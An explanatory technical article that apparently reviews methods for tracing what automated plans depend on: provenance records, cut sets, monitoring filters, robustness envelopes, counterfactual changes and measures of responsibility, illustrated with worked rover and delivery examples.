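A planner has to infer that some preconditions hold. For example, a rule might state that a vehicle can transmit from one waypoint to another if the second is visible from the first. SHOP3's theorem prover applies such rules, and the extended version of SHOP3 traces a conclusion through the rule to the facts behind it. It doesn't record the rule itself as a dependency, although Friedman and colleagues say adding this would be trivial.

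The record can contain only what the planner used. If the definition of "take an image" has no condition about clouds, SHOP3 never checks for them, and the record will contain no dependency on the weather. An operator can use the record to find a doubtful fact that the plan relies on, but not to find a requirement that the domain model's author forgot.

### Translating the plan into entities, activities and agents

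A second program translates SHOP3's record into a standard vocabulary. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a data model for provenance with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

| In the plan | Type | How the record connects it |
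|---|---|---|
| Information source, such as the terrain map | Entity | Beliefs derive from it |
| Belief, such as "the rover is at waypoint 3" | Entity | Steps use it, and steps can generate it |
| Step, such as taking an image | Activity | It uses beliefs and generates new ones |
| Vehicle | Agent | The record associates it with the steps it performs |

A shared vocabulary lets the plan's record link to other records, such as an account of how surveyors made the map or how reliable a sensor has been. The operator can then trace a step through the planner's beliefs to work done before planning began.

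W3C designed the vocabulary to describe the past, and explains that the past tense in relation names such as "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" expresses what happened, as opposed to what may or will happen. Friedman and colleagues apply the same relations to steps that vehicles have not yet performed and may never perform. *Storied Past, Bright Future* (2022), which describes a conference panel on provenance, distinguishes retrospective provenance (what did happen), prospective provenance (what will happen) and subjunctive provenance (what could happen). A plan's record is prospective, but when an operator removes parts of it to see what would follow, the exercise becomes subjunctive.

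To work out what a goal depends on, the software also has to know which connections are alternatives. In the method described in the patent *Machine Architecture for Computerized Plan Analysis with Provenance* (Friedman, Goldman and colleagues, 2022), a step needs all of the beliefs it uses, and a belief needs all of the sources from which it derives. But if several steps can generate the same belief, any one of them is enough. This affects how people should enter corroborating evidence. If someone lists two maps as sources of one belief, the software will treat both as necessary. To show that either map would do, they would have to enter two separate activities, each of which generates the belief from one map.

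The full version of the patent's example plan has nine actions, twelve beliefs, two vehicles and two maps, all connected to one goal.

### Working back from the goal

A truth-maintenance system stores each belief with its justifications, which connect it to the beliefs it follows from. Some also identify which sets of basic elements would be enough to support a belief. Friedman and colleagues do the same for every belief and step in a plan. Each sufficient set is a support set, and the collection of all support sets of an element m is its environment, E(m).

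Their algorithm starts from the goals and follows the connections backwards until it reaches elements with nothing behind them. It visits each element once and combines support sets according to the kind of connection:

- A basic element x, such as a vehicle or a map, supports itself, so E(x) = {{x}}.
- If m needs both a and b, each support set of m joins one support set of a with one of b: E(m) = {S ∪ T : S ∈ E(a), T ∈ E(b)}.
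- If either a or b is enough for m, the support sets of both count: E(m) = E(a) ∪ E(b).

The software can drop any support set that contains another one, because the extra elements add nothing.

In the simplified plan, the flier needs itself and the elevation map to get into position, so the environment of that step is {{flier1, elevation map}}. Taking the image also requires V, which gives {{flier1, elevation map, V}}. Sending the image brings in nothing new. The same reasoning for the rover gives {{rover0, terrain map, V}}. Since one image is enough, the goal collects the support sets of both routes:

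E(goal) = {{flier1, elevation map, V}, {rover0, terrain map, V}}

An element is necessary if it belongs to every support set. Here that is true only of V.

The simplified plan treats V as a basic belief. In the full plan, Friedman and colleagues trace both vehicles' image-taking steps to V and to one source with a high confidence rating. Of the two maps, only the elevation map has a high rating, so V must derive from it. If the software traces V back to that map, the rover's support set becomes {rover0, terrain map, elevation map} and the flier's becomes {flier1, elevation map}. The rover needs the elevation map to know where to point the camera, though not to find its way. An error in the elevation map could therefore make both vehicles fail, even though the plan seems to give each vehicle its own map. The operator can see this from the record only if it traces V back to the elevation map.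 The rest of this section uses the simplified plan.

### Removing parts of the plan

Friedman and colleagues call removing elements "refutation". Their display shows the plan as a network, with sources on the left and the goal on the right, next to an index of vehicles, sources, types of belief and types of action. The user can switch off a single element or a whole category, and the display shows which steps and goals have lost all support.

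Behind the display is an operation called contraction. To remove a set of elements N, the software keeps only the support sets that contain none of them:

E(m)/N = {S ∈ E(m) : N ∩ S = ∅}

| N, the elements to remove | Support sets left for the goal |
|---|---|
| flier1 | {rover0, terrain map, V} |
| terrain map | {flier1, elevation map, V} |
| V | none |
| flier1 and rover0 | none |

When no support set is left, N is a cut set. A cut set is minimal if the goal would survive once any one of its elements came back. The minimal cut sets of this plan follow from E(goal). V belongs to both support sets, so {V} is a cut set by itself. Any other minimal cut set must break the flier's route and the rover's route separately. It therefore needs one element from {flier1, elevation map} and one from {rover0, terrain map}, which gives four pairs:

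- {flier1, rover0}
- {flier1, terrain map}
- {elevation map, rover0}
- {elevation map, terrain map}

The two pairs that mix a vehicle with a map are the easiest to overlook. An operator might check that the plan still works if one vehicle breaks down, and then that it still works if one map is wrong, without testing both failures together. If the flier is being repaired while the terrain map is out of date, the goal fails.

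Friedman and colleagues write that if contraction leaves E(m)/N empty, at least one element of N is necessary for m, and the 2022 patent repeats this. This conclusion does not follow. If N = {flier1, rover0}, removing both vehicles leaves the goal without support, but neither vehicle is necessary, because the other can do the job. An empty result shows only that the elements of N together form a cut set. To find out whether an element x is necessary, the software has to remove x alone and check whether E(m)/{x} is empty.

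The sentence is true if it means that at least one of the two vehicles must work, but neither one in particular has to. An operator who misread it might refuse to release either vehicle for maintenance, even though the plan could spare one.

The demonstration by Friedman and colleagues could lead to the same mistake. They switch off the terrain map, then the flier, then the whole category of image-taking actions. The goal can still be reached after the first two removals but not after the last. The category contains two actions, one for each vehicle, and the goal could still be reached if either one alone were removed.

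Refutation also requires the user to choose which elements to remove. A plan with five basic elements has only ten pairs to test. A plan with 100 has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and an operator will test a few that come to mind. If software listed the smallest cut sets, the operator would not have to guess. Friedman and colleagues do not describe such a list, but the support sets contain everything needed to produce one.

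### The cost of the index

Friedman and colleagues state that once the environments exist, the software can answer questions about necessity and sufficiency in constant time, meaning the time does not grow with the size of the plan. They also state that the underlying algorithms scale easily to larger datasets. Both claims need qualification, because even if the algorithm visits each element only once, it may have to record an enormous number of support sets at that element.

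Suppose a goal requires 20 pieces of information, and each can come from either of two sources. Each support set contains one source for each piece, so the 40 sources produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, support sets. A plan that needed 30 such pieces would have more than a billion.

The same plan has only 20 minimal cut sets, each with two elements, because the goal fails only if some piece of information loses both of its sources. In another plan, the cut sets may far outnumber the support sets. If a goal has 20 independent routes and each route depends on two elements of its own, there are 20 support sets and 1,048,576 minimal cut sets, because a cut set has to break every route and can break each in two ways. Designers therefore can't assume that either list will always be manageable.

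Testing one removal takes much less computation than building the full index. The software can mark the chosen elements as lost and work forwards through the plan. A step fails if anything it needs has failed, and a belief fails if all the steps that could generate it have failed. This takes a single pass over the connections, even in the plan with a million support sets. The full index is worth building when users will ask many questions about a plan with few alternatives.

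Many plans have few alternatives. If a plan provides exactly one way to reach each goal, each goal has one support set, and everything in that set is necessary. Removing any element of the set makes the goal fail, so the operator gains more from seeing which sources and beliefs the set contains than from removing them one at a time. Friedman and colleagues recommend their approach especially for plans with several goals, or with several actions that achieve the same goal.

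Keeping the record also takes computation. Friedman and colleagues claim that tracking provenance does not make the planner less efficient or the search more complex, but they report no timings. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, gives some idea of when causal links are worth having. It tested three programs that repair plans after something unexpected has happened. One of them, SHOPFixer, works on plans from SHOP3 and uses a graph of causal links to find the first part of the plan that will fail. If no part will fail, it leaves the plan unchanged. Another program has no such graph and simulates the remaining steps after a disturbance.

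Zaidins and colleagues say the causal-link analysis takes a lot of computation. In tests on three sets of standard planning problems, the links improved SHOPFixer's performance on larger problems by narrowing the search, while on smaller problems the simulation could be faster because it had little overhead. These results concern repair, not explanation, so they don't settle how much time provenance adds to planning. They do suggest that a small demonstration is a poor guide to whether the benefits of the links justify the extra computation. Operators can also inspect causal links before anything has gone wrong, a benefit that repair times don't measure.

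### Which questions the record can answer

The method can answer only some of the six questions that Fox and colleagues set out. To find out why the plan includes an action, an operator points to it on the display. The network then shows the beliefs and sources that made the action possible, and the later steps and goals that depend on it. The operator can also ask what the terrain map affects, and the display highlights the rover's route.

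An operator can approach the two questions about replanning by removing a belief. Suppose a landslide blocks the rover's track between waypoints 3 and 1, and the operator removes the belief that the rover can cross there. The rover's route loses its support but the flier's route remains, so the plan can still deliver the image and nobody has to replan. If the flier is already unavailable, the goal loses its support too, and the display shows which missing belief is responsible. Friedman and colleagues also let the operator lower the confidence rating of a doubtful vehicle, and the software then adjusts the ratings of everything that depends on it.

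When the user asks why the plan is safer than an alternative, the same ratings allow a comparison of the two routes by the reliability of their sources, but they do not cover fuel or time.

The record omits the options that SHOP3 rejected, so it cannot be used to answer "Why didn't you do something else?" or "Why can't you do that?" Friedman and colleagues suggest that the planner could record its decision points, which would explain some of its choices locally. Hayes's planner kept such a record. Polyak and Tate found that planning researchers had given less attention to the reasons behind decisions than to causes or dependencies.

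The missing options also affect what refutation means. In Fox and colleagues' two-rover example, the original plan has Rover0 collect the rock sample. If an operator removed Rover0 from a provenance record of that plan, the rock data would lose all support, and the display would show the goal as unreachable. But when Fox and colleagues ran the planner again, Rover1 did all the work and finished only ten time units later. Losing support in the record means only that this plan can no longer reach the goal. An operator would need to run the planner again to find out whether another plan could, and one who confuses the two may cancel a mission that only needed replanning.

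### Gaps in the record and in the evidence

In their companion paper on intelligence analysis, Friedman and colleagues say that all of this works only if every program that contributes to the record logs its provenance correctly, completely and at the right level of detail. Otherwise, they warn, refutation becomes unusable or, worse, misleading. They conclude that an organisation should admit only programs that do this.

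The level of detail is easy to get wrong. Suppose the flier's software and the rover's software log the visibility of the objective under separate names, V₁ and V₂. The environment of the goal becomes {{flier1, elevation map, V₁}, {rover0, terrain map, V₂}}. No element now belongs to both support sets, so the display would show that the goal can survive the loss of any one of them, even though the same hill may block the view for both vehicles. Omitting or splitting a dependency makes a plan look safer than it is. For an operator deciding whether to approve the plan, this is more dangerous than omitting an alternative, which makes the plan look more fragile than it is.

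A complete record can be too large to read. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their display cannot show a plan with hundreds of elements intuitively unless the software summarises or filters it. They treat this as a user-experience problem, separate from computation. It may be the more serious obstacle in practice, because an operator with a few minutes to approve a plan cannot search a large network for the one belief that matters. A short list of the smallest cut sets would give the operator less to read, but it would omit the chains of reasoning that make a dependency believable.

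The published evidence for the method, a demonstration on simple example plans, shows that the software can compute these dependencies. It doesn't show that operators understand them or make better decisions as a result, and the paper on plans reports no user study. Some of the team continued the work in *Provenance as a Substrate for Human Sensemaking and Explanation of Machine Collaborators* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2021). The 2022 patent describes the same example and analyses as the original paper. The 2025 comparison by Zaidins and colleagues measures how well programs repair plans, without any human participants.

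Support sets also treat every element as either available or lost. An operator can remove the belief "The rover has enough charge to reach waypoint 1" to see which steps need that charge, but the record doesn't show how much charge the rover can lose before the belief becomes false.

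## How far can the world change before the plan fails?

Two kinds of change can make a plan fail. A fact the plan depends on can become false, as when a landslide closes a track, or a quantity can move away from its planned value, as when the track stays open but the drive takes ten minutes longer. Software can monitor the facts by checking a list of them. Each quantity needs a limit on how far it can move, and that limit often depends on the values of the other quantities.

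### Watching the facts a plan needs

The underwater vehicle that found two waypoints unconnected was running ROSPlan, a framework that links planners to robots. ROSPlan keeps a knowledge base, which is its current description of the world, and checks every change to it against a filter. Fox and colleagues explain how the software builds the filter once it has a plan:

1. It takes the static facts of the problem, meaning those that no action can change.
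2. It collects the preconditions of all the actions in the plan.
3. It keeps the static facts that appear among those preconditions.
4. It adds the objects that those facts mention.

For every planned journey between two waypoints, the filter therefore contains both waypoints and the fact that they are connected. When the vehicle found a connection missing, ROSPlan deleted that fact from the knowledge base, which set off an alarm. The alarm identifies the fact that changed and the step that depends on it, which answers the question "Why do I need to replan at this point?"

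The filter can also help answer "Why do I not need to replan at this point?" If the missing connection had been between two waypoints that the plan never links, there would have been no alarm, and the software could have shown the operator that no step used that connection.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that all is well, because the filter covers only static facts, meaning those that no action can change. If one step switches a machine on and a passer-by switches it off again, the filter does not react, since actions can change whether the machine is on. It also misses an unexpected current that slows the vehicle down, because no fact on the list has become false. For such delays, Fox and colleagues point to research on networks of timing constraints.

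An alarm can also be unnecessary. ROSPlan builds the filter from the whole plan, and the procedure that Fox and colleagues describe has no step for dropping facts that only finished actions used. Unless the software drops them, the alarm would go off when a connection is lost that the vehicle has already used and no longer needs. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* adds that a failure may be temporary. For example, a traffic jam may clear in the hours before the driver reaches that road. The plan shows when the affected step is due, but the operator also needs an estimate, from another source, of how long the problem is likely to last.

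The filter also does not show why a fact changed. In May 2005, the operators of NASA's Opportunity rover noticed that it was moving less than expected across a Martian dune. They could not see the ground properly, but they inferred that the rover was stuck in loose soil and made a new plan to free it. Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk (2012), in *DISCOVERHISTORY*, automated this kind of inference. Their program compares its predictions with its observations and searches for the fewest changes to its account of the past that would remove the contradiction. It can add an unobserved event, remove a wrongly predicted one, or revise a hidden fact about the starting situation. If a rover tries to leave a location and does not move, one possible explanation is a pit there. In two simulated domains, a planning program reached its goals significantly more often with these explanations than without them.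 The cause matters to operators because a new plan that ignores the pit will fail too.

### Watching the reasons for choosing the plan

A plan can also become the wrong choice even though every fact it needs to work still holds. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, made a planner record the reasons for its choices and monitor the facts behind them. The monitors run during planning, which can take days for a large military operation.

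Suppose a planner would prefer to land a helicopter in Washington, but the weather there is bad, so it plans a landing in Pittsburgh. It monitors the weather in Pittsburgh, because fog would make the current plan unusable, and in Washington, because a clear sky would remove the reason for rejecting that option. Other monitors track whole sets of objects. If the plan is to load every package in Pittsburgh, any new package that arrives there must be loaded too.

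| What changes | What the monitor suggests |
|---|---|
| A condition the plan relied on becomes false | Add steps to restore it, or switch to another option |
| A condition the plan was going to achieve is already true | Cut the steps that would have achieved it |
| A condition no action can restore, such as clear weather, fails | Switch to another option |
| An obstacle to a rejected option disappears | Consider switching to that option |

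The last row covers rejected options, which a provenance record leaves out. It shows that the answer to "Why do I need to replan at this point?" can also be that the current plan still works, but the original reason for preferring it no longer holds.

Veloso and colleagues tested the monitors on artificial problems with plans of up to 30 steps. While the planner was working, they changed the world so that a shorter plan became possible. The planner with monitors switched to it and finished sooner, though it saved less time when the change came late. In another test, they removed a condition that no action could restore, and the planner produced correct plans only when it had monitors. The researchers called these experiments preliminary, and they had chosen changes that the monitors tracked. The tests therefore show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would help. The researchers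 also left open how the planner should decide whether a change is worth acting on. If it switched at every small improvement, the operator would have to approve a new plan each time.

### The robustness envelope

For quantities, the counterpart of a list of facts is a region of safe values. In *Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans*, Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues (2019) replace chosen numbers in a plan or its domain model with parameters. The robustness envelope is the set of all parameter values for which the plan remains valid:

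Λ = {(v₁, …, vₙ) : the plan with values v₁, …, vₙ is valid for the problem with those values}

A plan is valid here only if every execution that its timing rules permit satisfies all the preconditions and reaches the goal.

Their example is a robot that drives from S to D to collect data, then on to T to transmit it. The first drive takes at least 60 minutes and must end by minute 100. The second takes at least 120 minutes and must end within 200 minutes of collecting the data. Driving uses 0.4 per cent of the battery per minute, so the robot can drive for 250 minutes in total. If the drives take x and y minutes, the envelope is:

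60 ≤ x ≤ 100, 120 ≤ y ≤ 200, x + y ≤ 250

The planner schedules drives of 60 and 120 minutes, which leave 28 per cent of the charge at the planned drain rate of 0.4 per cent per minute. With those drive times, the battery could drain at 0.56 per cent per minute, 39 per cent faster than planned, before running out. But the flexible version of the plan lets the robot take up to 80 minutes for the first drive and 150 for the second. The charge must then last 230 minutes, so the highest safe rate is about 0.43 per cent per minute, less than 9 per cent above the planned rate. Allowing slower drives therefore removes most of the safety margin, and an operator could not tell this from the expected charge on arrival.

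An envelope treats any number without a parameter as exact. The envelope for x and y permits drives of 100 and 150 minutes, but only if the drain rate is 0.4. At a rate of 0.45, those drives would need 112.5 per cent of the battery. An operator therefore has to know which quantities the software varied as well as the limits it found. Like a provenance record, an envelope leaves out any condition that is missing from the domain model.

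Finding the exact envelope takes a lot of computation. The software starts from a formula that describes every possible execution, and must reduce it to one that contains only the parameters. The computation needed for this step can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. In the 2019 experiments, computing envelopes with four parameters took between 8 and 68 seconds for six problems about a solar-powered rover. The software ran out of time on all six problems about refuelling a generator, also with four parameters.

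### Why a step has no single safe delay

The exact envelope is awkward to use during execution because the limit on x depends on y. Cashmore and colleagues therefore also look for a box inside the envelope, which they call a decoupled robustness envelope. The box gives each quantity its own fixed range, and the plan works for any combination of values within those ranges.

A smaller example shows what this simplification costs. A robot must do two tasks in sequence and finish both within 60 minutes. The planner expects them to take 20 and 25 minutes, which leaves 15 minutes to spare. The envelope contains every pair of durations that adds up to 60 or less, and both of these boxes fit inside it:

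- [0, 30] × [0, 30], where the slowest case is 30 + 30 = 60 minutes
- [0, 35] × [0, 25], where the slowest case is 35 + 25 = 60 minutes

With the square box, the first task can run 10 minutes late and the second 5 minutes late. With the other box, the first task can run 15 minutes late but the second can't be late at all, so neither box contains the other.

How much delay a step can absorb therefore depends on the other steps. Either task can absorb 15 minutes if the other is on time. A display that put "15 minutes" beside each task would be correct for each one alone, but an operator who allowed both delays would have a plan that took 75 minutes. The limit also changes as the plan runs. Once the first task has finished, the second can take whatever remains of the 60 minutes.

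Software can choose a box by maximising the total width of its ranges, as Cashmore and colleagues suggest, but this rule doesn't separate the two boxes here. Both have a total width of 60, as does every other box that stretches from zero to the deadline. Their own example also has a tie. They report [60, 100] × [120, 150] as the best box for the two drives, with a total width of 70 minutes, but fixing the first drive at 60 minutes and letting the second take from 120 to 190 gives the same total. Somebody has to decide which step should get the spare time. Cashmore and colleagues let the user weight some parameters more heavily than others, and an operator reading the result needs to know those weights.

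### Widening the box step by step

Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Anytime Computation and Execution of Decoupled Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans*, found a way to build a box without computing the exact envelope first:

1. Start with a box that contains only the planned values. Give each parameter a step size, normally equal to its planned value.
2. Pick a parameter and a direction, and widen its range by one step.
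3. Ask a logic solver whether the plan works at every point of the wider box. If it does, keep the wider box.
4. If it doesn't, go back to the previous box and mark that direction as blocked. When both directions are blocked for a parameter, halve its step and try both again.
5. Stop when every step is smaller than a chosen precision.

The solver searches for a counterexample, such as a combination of values inside the box that breaks a precondition or misses the goal. If it proves that none exists, the whole box is safe. It cannot test the points in the box one by one because there are infinitely many.

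In the two-task example, suppose the software widens the first task's range as far as it can, to a precision of one minute, before turning to the second. It starts with a step of 20 minutes. Raising the upper limit to 40 fails, because 40 + 25 is more than 60, but reducing the lower limit from 20 to 0, the minimum, succeeds. The software then halves the step to 10 and raises the upper limit to 30, and halves it again to 5 and raises the limit to 35. Smaller steps all fail. For the second task, the software can reduce the lower limit to 0 but cannot raise the upper limit above 25, because the first task's range uses all the spare time. The result is [0, 35] × [0, 25].

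If the software starts with the second task instead, it ends with a box of about [0, 20] × [0, 39], which leaves the first task no allowance for delay. If it switches to the second task when the first has reached 30, it ends just inside the square box. The order in which the software picks parameters can therefore affect which step looks fragile, even though that order is unrelated to the mission.

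Every intermediate box is safe, so the software can stop early and use the current one. In every test problem the algorithm solved, the box reached more than 70 per cent of its final total width within 50 steps. The algorithm was also much faster than the exact method. On a set of robot delivery problems with 1 to 33 parameters, it solved 15 within an hour each, while the exact method solved 3.

### Do envelopes improve execution?

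The same paper tests whether the boxes help a robot decide when to replan. In the simulation, a robot had to collect a part, assemble a product and deliver it before a deadline. The main assembly steps averaged 120 to 170 seconds, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds, so long delays were common. A robot that was running late could drop its order and start another with a later deadline. The researchers generated 100 problems with different deadlines.

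One version of the software replanned when a duration fell outside the box. The others replanned when a duration differed from the plan by more than a fixed percentage. The table gives the share of successful runs, with the average number of replannings in those runs in brackets.

| When the robot replans | 1 duration parameter | 3 duration parameters | 5 duration parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the box | 92.2% (0.1) | 83.2% (0.2) | 63.0% (0.1) |
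| More than 60% off plan | 78.8% (0.4) | 59.4% (0.7) | 44.5% (1.1) |
| More than 20% off plan | 44.4% (0.8) | 6.3% (1.0) | 0.8% (1.9) |
| Any difference | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The box helped because it was tied to the deadline. A robot using it could recognise that the first order would be late and switch while there was still time. A fixed percentage isn't tied to the deadline, so it can interrupt a plan over a harmless delay or let the robot continue towards a deadline it can no longer meet.

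When battery use varied instead of time, the software with the box succeeded in 99.2 per cent of runs, compared with 86.8 per cent for the software with a 60 per cent tolerance. Both replanned 0.1 times on average, so the benefit there came from better-timed replanning.

These results probably overstate the advantage somewhat. The fixed rule's success rate was still rising at 60 per cent, the widest tolerance tested, so a wider tolerance might have done better. The averages for replanning also leave out failed runs, where a robot may have replanned many times. The software acted on the box without human involvement, so Cashmore and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions when they can see the box.

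### How likely is the world to leave the envelope?

An envelope contains no probabilities. In *Robustness in Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, Brooks, Reed and colleagues (2015) criticise measures of schedule flexibility for ignoring how delays arise in practice, and define robustness as the likelihood that the plan succeeds.

The difference is large even in the two-task example. Suppose the durations are independent and normally distributed, with means of 20 and 25 minutes. If each has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the robot misses the deadline about 2 per cent of the time. Raising both standard deviations to 10 minutes increases this to 14 per cent, although the envelope stays the same.

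The chance of leaving a box is a poor estimate of the chance of failure. With a standard deviation of 10, at least one task leaves the square box about 42 per cent of the time, three times as often as the robot misses its deadline. If the first task takes 32 minutes, it is outside its range, but the plan still succeeds as long as the second takes no more than 28. For an operator, leaving the box means that success is no longer guaranteed, not that failure is likely. Recomputing the box after each step would avoid some false alarms, and Cashmore and colleagues suggest running their algorithm during execution as future work.

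For realistic plans, software usually has to estimate such probabilities by simulation. It runs the plan many times, drawing each uncertain quantity from a distribution each time, and counts the failures. An analyst can also compare the failed and successful runs to see which quantities matter most. Simulation works on models too complicated for a solver. For instance, the 2019 envelope software could not handle a parameter multiplied by another varying quantity.

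Simulation cannot prove that a plan is safe. If 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. The estimate also depends on the distributions chosen for the simulation. In the two-task example, the 14 per cent figure assumes that the delays are independent. If the same bad weather slows both tasks equally, the figure rises to 23 per cent, although neither task has become less reliable. An operator given a simulated success rate needs to know which factors the simulation varied and whether it varied them together or independently.

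In *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications* (2025), Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues argue that assessing a plan's robustness to varying conditions reduces the need for burdensome replanning. They focus on noise from sensors, actuators and surroundings in fields such as urban traffic control.

### Is there a cheap repair?

An envelope also doesn't show what happens after the plan leaves it. The operator may need a completely new plan, or may only have to swap two steps.

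In *Robust Plan Execution with Unexpected Observations*, Lima, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) studied repairs that reorder or skip steps. They point out that envelopes cover durations and other numbers but not unexpected facts. In their example, two robots travel to a machine, one switches it on, and together they load an item. If the first robot finds the machine already on, it can skip that step. To allow this, the software drops the rule that each step must wait for the earlier step meant to support it. It then searches for every order of the remaining steps that would work from the current situation, and follows the one most likely to succeed.

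In simulated deliveries without deadlines, this reduced the average number of replannings from 1.6 to 0.9 for two orders and from 2.0 to 0.9 for three. With deadlines, the average fell from 2.9 to 0.7, but the success rate also fell, from 97 to 91 per cent. Lima and colleagues attribute the drop in success to the time the software spent searching for valid orders. The drop is about five runs in 90, so chance could also explain it. If the search is responsible, a repair that avoids replanning can still take long enough to make a robot miss its deadline.

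Repairing a plan also leaves the operator who approved the original with fewer new steps to check than planning again from scratch would. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared the two methods and found that repair preserved more of the original plan.

### The smallest change that makes a difference

Simulation shows how often a plan fails under assumed conditions, while a counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would have led to a different result. Recent work on planning has applied this idea to both the plan and the problem.

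*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) describes a method that changes the plan. Given a sequence of actions and its outcome, the method looks for the most similar sequence with a different outcome. For example, if an applicant did not get a job, it looks for the smallest change in what the applicant did that would have led to an offer.

Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, change the problem rather than the plan. In their example, a truck has to deliver meat to a butcher's and coffee to a coffee shop. The truck and the goods are at the depot, but the driver is at the coffee shop and cannot walk along the roads, so no plan exists. Their method looks for the smallest change to the problem that would allow one, which in this case is to have the driver start at the depot.

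The user writes a condition for the plan in a temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "the truck eventually returns to the depot". The method can then look for the smallest change to the planning problem that lets at least one plan meet the condition, or that makes every plan meet it. It can change the starting facts, the goal or the preconditions of actions.

To find the "nearest" change to the starting facts, Gigante and colleagues count how many facts differ. By that count alone, the smallest fix for the delivery problem would be to add the fact that the driver is at the depot without deleting the fact that he is at the coffee shop, which would put him in two places at once. Gigante and colleagues therefore let the user add plausibility constraints to rule out such impossible situations, but the domain's author has to think of these constraints.

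In five of the six cases the paper analyses, deciding whether a suitable change exists within a given budget belongs to the same complexity class as finding a plan at all. This is encouraging because planners routinely solve problems in that class, but it doesn't guarantee a quick answer. The paper provides a basis for practical algorithms but doesn't report timings on real problems.

Both methods look for changes that would bring about a wanted outcome. Someone approving a plan has more use for the smallest change that would make it fail. For facts, that is the smallest cut set in the plan's record. The definitions of Gigante and colleagues always require the altered problem to have at least one valid plan, so they do not directly supply a change that would make the goal unreachable by any plan.

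For quantities, the smallest change that breaks the plan is the shortest distance out of the envelope, which depends on how distance is measured. In the two-task example, the plan fails if one task runs more than 15 minutes late, or if both run more than 7.5 minutes late. Operators who saw only the 15-minute figure on a display would not know that two shorter delays can also break the plan.

The smallest change that makes a plan fail is not necessarily the most likely one. If a method measures change by counting the facts that differ, fog at two airfields is a bigger change than the collapse of one bridge, although fog is far more common. A counterfactual can alert an operator to a weakness that random simulation might miss because the change that exposes it is rare. To decide whether to guard against that change, the operator still needs an estimate of how likely it is and how much harm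 it would do.

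## When does a plan depend on a single agent or source?

Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) note in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* that most planning algorithms add only one task to supply each precondition. Two tasks may supply the same precondition, but only because the algorithms typically don't check for duplicates. In such a plan, nearly every agent with a task is a single point of failure. A list of the agents the plan cannot do without would correctly include almost the whole team, but it would not help an operator decide which vehicle to service first.

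It is more useful to know what the mission would lose without an agent, which other agent could take over, and what drawbacks that would have. In Fox and colleagues' two-rover mission, for example, the plan depended on both rovers. Rover1 could take over from Rover0, but not the other way round.

### Degrees of responsibility

Alechina and colleagues wanted to grade agents instead of sorting them into essential and inessential. They started from failed plans, such as a highway upgrade that misses its deadline, and asked how responsible each team member was for the failure.

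They turn the plan into a causal model, a set of true-or-false variables with an equation for each. For a task t assigned to agent a, en(t) means that the task is enabled, in_a(t) that the agent intends to do it, and pf(t) that the agent performs it. The central equation is:

pf(t) = en(t) ∧ in_a(t)

A task is enabled if the agents have performed all the tasks in at least one set that supplies its preconditions, and no other task has since undone their effects. The plan succeeds if its final task, "Finish", is performed.

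A cause of failure is a set of omitted tasks such that the plan would have succeeded if the agents had performed all of them, but not if they had performed only some. An omission's degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest cause that contains it, or 0 if no cause contains it. An agent that accounts for m of the k omissions in a cause scores m/k, and if there are several possible causes, the agent's highest score counts.

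In an example from Alechina and colleagues, one contractor lays cables for traffic signals and another surfaces the road over them. If only the surfacing is missing, the surfacing contractor's degree of responsibility is 1. In a second version, the surfacing contractor also has a preparatory task that must be done before the cables are laid, and skips both jobs. The cable layer could not start, so nobody knows whether they would have turned up. If they would have, the cable layer scores 0 and the surfacing contractor scores 2/2 = 1. If not, the plan had three omissions, so the cable layer scores 1/3 and the surfacing contractor 2/3. Alechina and colleagues handle this uncertainty with a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility. If there was a 30 per cent chance that the cable layer would have stayed away, their blame is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1.

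How long these scores take to compute depends on whether the plan contains alternatives. If only one set of earlier tasks can enable each task, software can compute responsibility and blame in polynomial time, so the running time stays manageable as plans grow. If there are alternatives, software can still find some cause of the failure in polynomial time. But deciding whether a particular agent's omission belongs to any cause is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether an agent's score reaches a given value. Every known algorithm for an NP-complete problem can take impractically long on some large cases. These results assume a fixed limit on the number of preconditions per task.

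### From blame to dependence

When an operator approves a plan, there is no failure to explain yet, but the same definition can grade how far the plan's expected success depends on each agent. Alechina and colleagues use the definition only for failures, but Chockler and Halpern introduced the measure in *Responsibility and Blame* with an example of success, an election victory. In the version worked out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), each voter for the winner has a degree of responsibility of 1 after a 6–5 vote, because any one of them could have reversed the result. After an 11–0 vote, the degree is 1/6, because six voters would have had to switch.

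For a plan, a cause of success is a minimal cut set, so an element's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal cut set that contains it. A sole performer scores 1, and each of two interchangeable performers scores 1/2. In the plan with the flier and the rover, the belief V that the objective is visible scores 1, while each vehicle and each map scores 1/2. If the flier is grounded, the scores of the rover and the terrain map rise to 1.

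The rule for agents also reveals false redundancy. Suppose one rover takes two photographs and either would meet the goal. Each photograph scores 1/2, but the rover controls both and scores 2/2 = 1. The rule can mislead in other cases because it counts tasks. If one vehicle sends two copies of an image and another sends one, their scores are 2/3 and 1/3, although the goal can still be met if either vehicle is lost. Treating each vehicle as one element is better for an operator worried about breakdowns, and gives both a score of 1/2.

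In a plan without alternatives, everything the goal needs scores exactly 1, so the score is easy to compute but the operator learns nothing new from it. Computing the score may take much more work when it would distinguish between agents. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which uses the same 1/k measure to explain failures in systems that combine software with physical machinery, approximates it by sampling random events.

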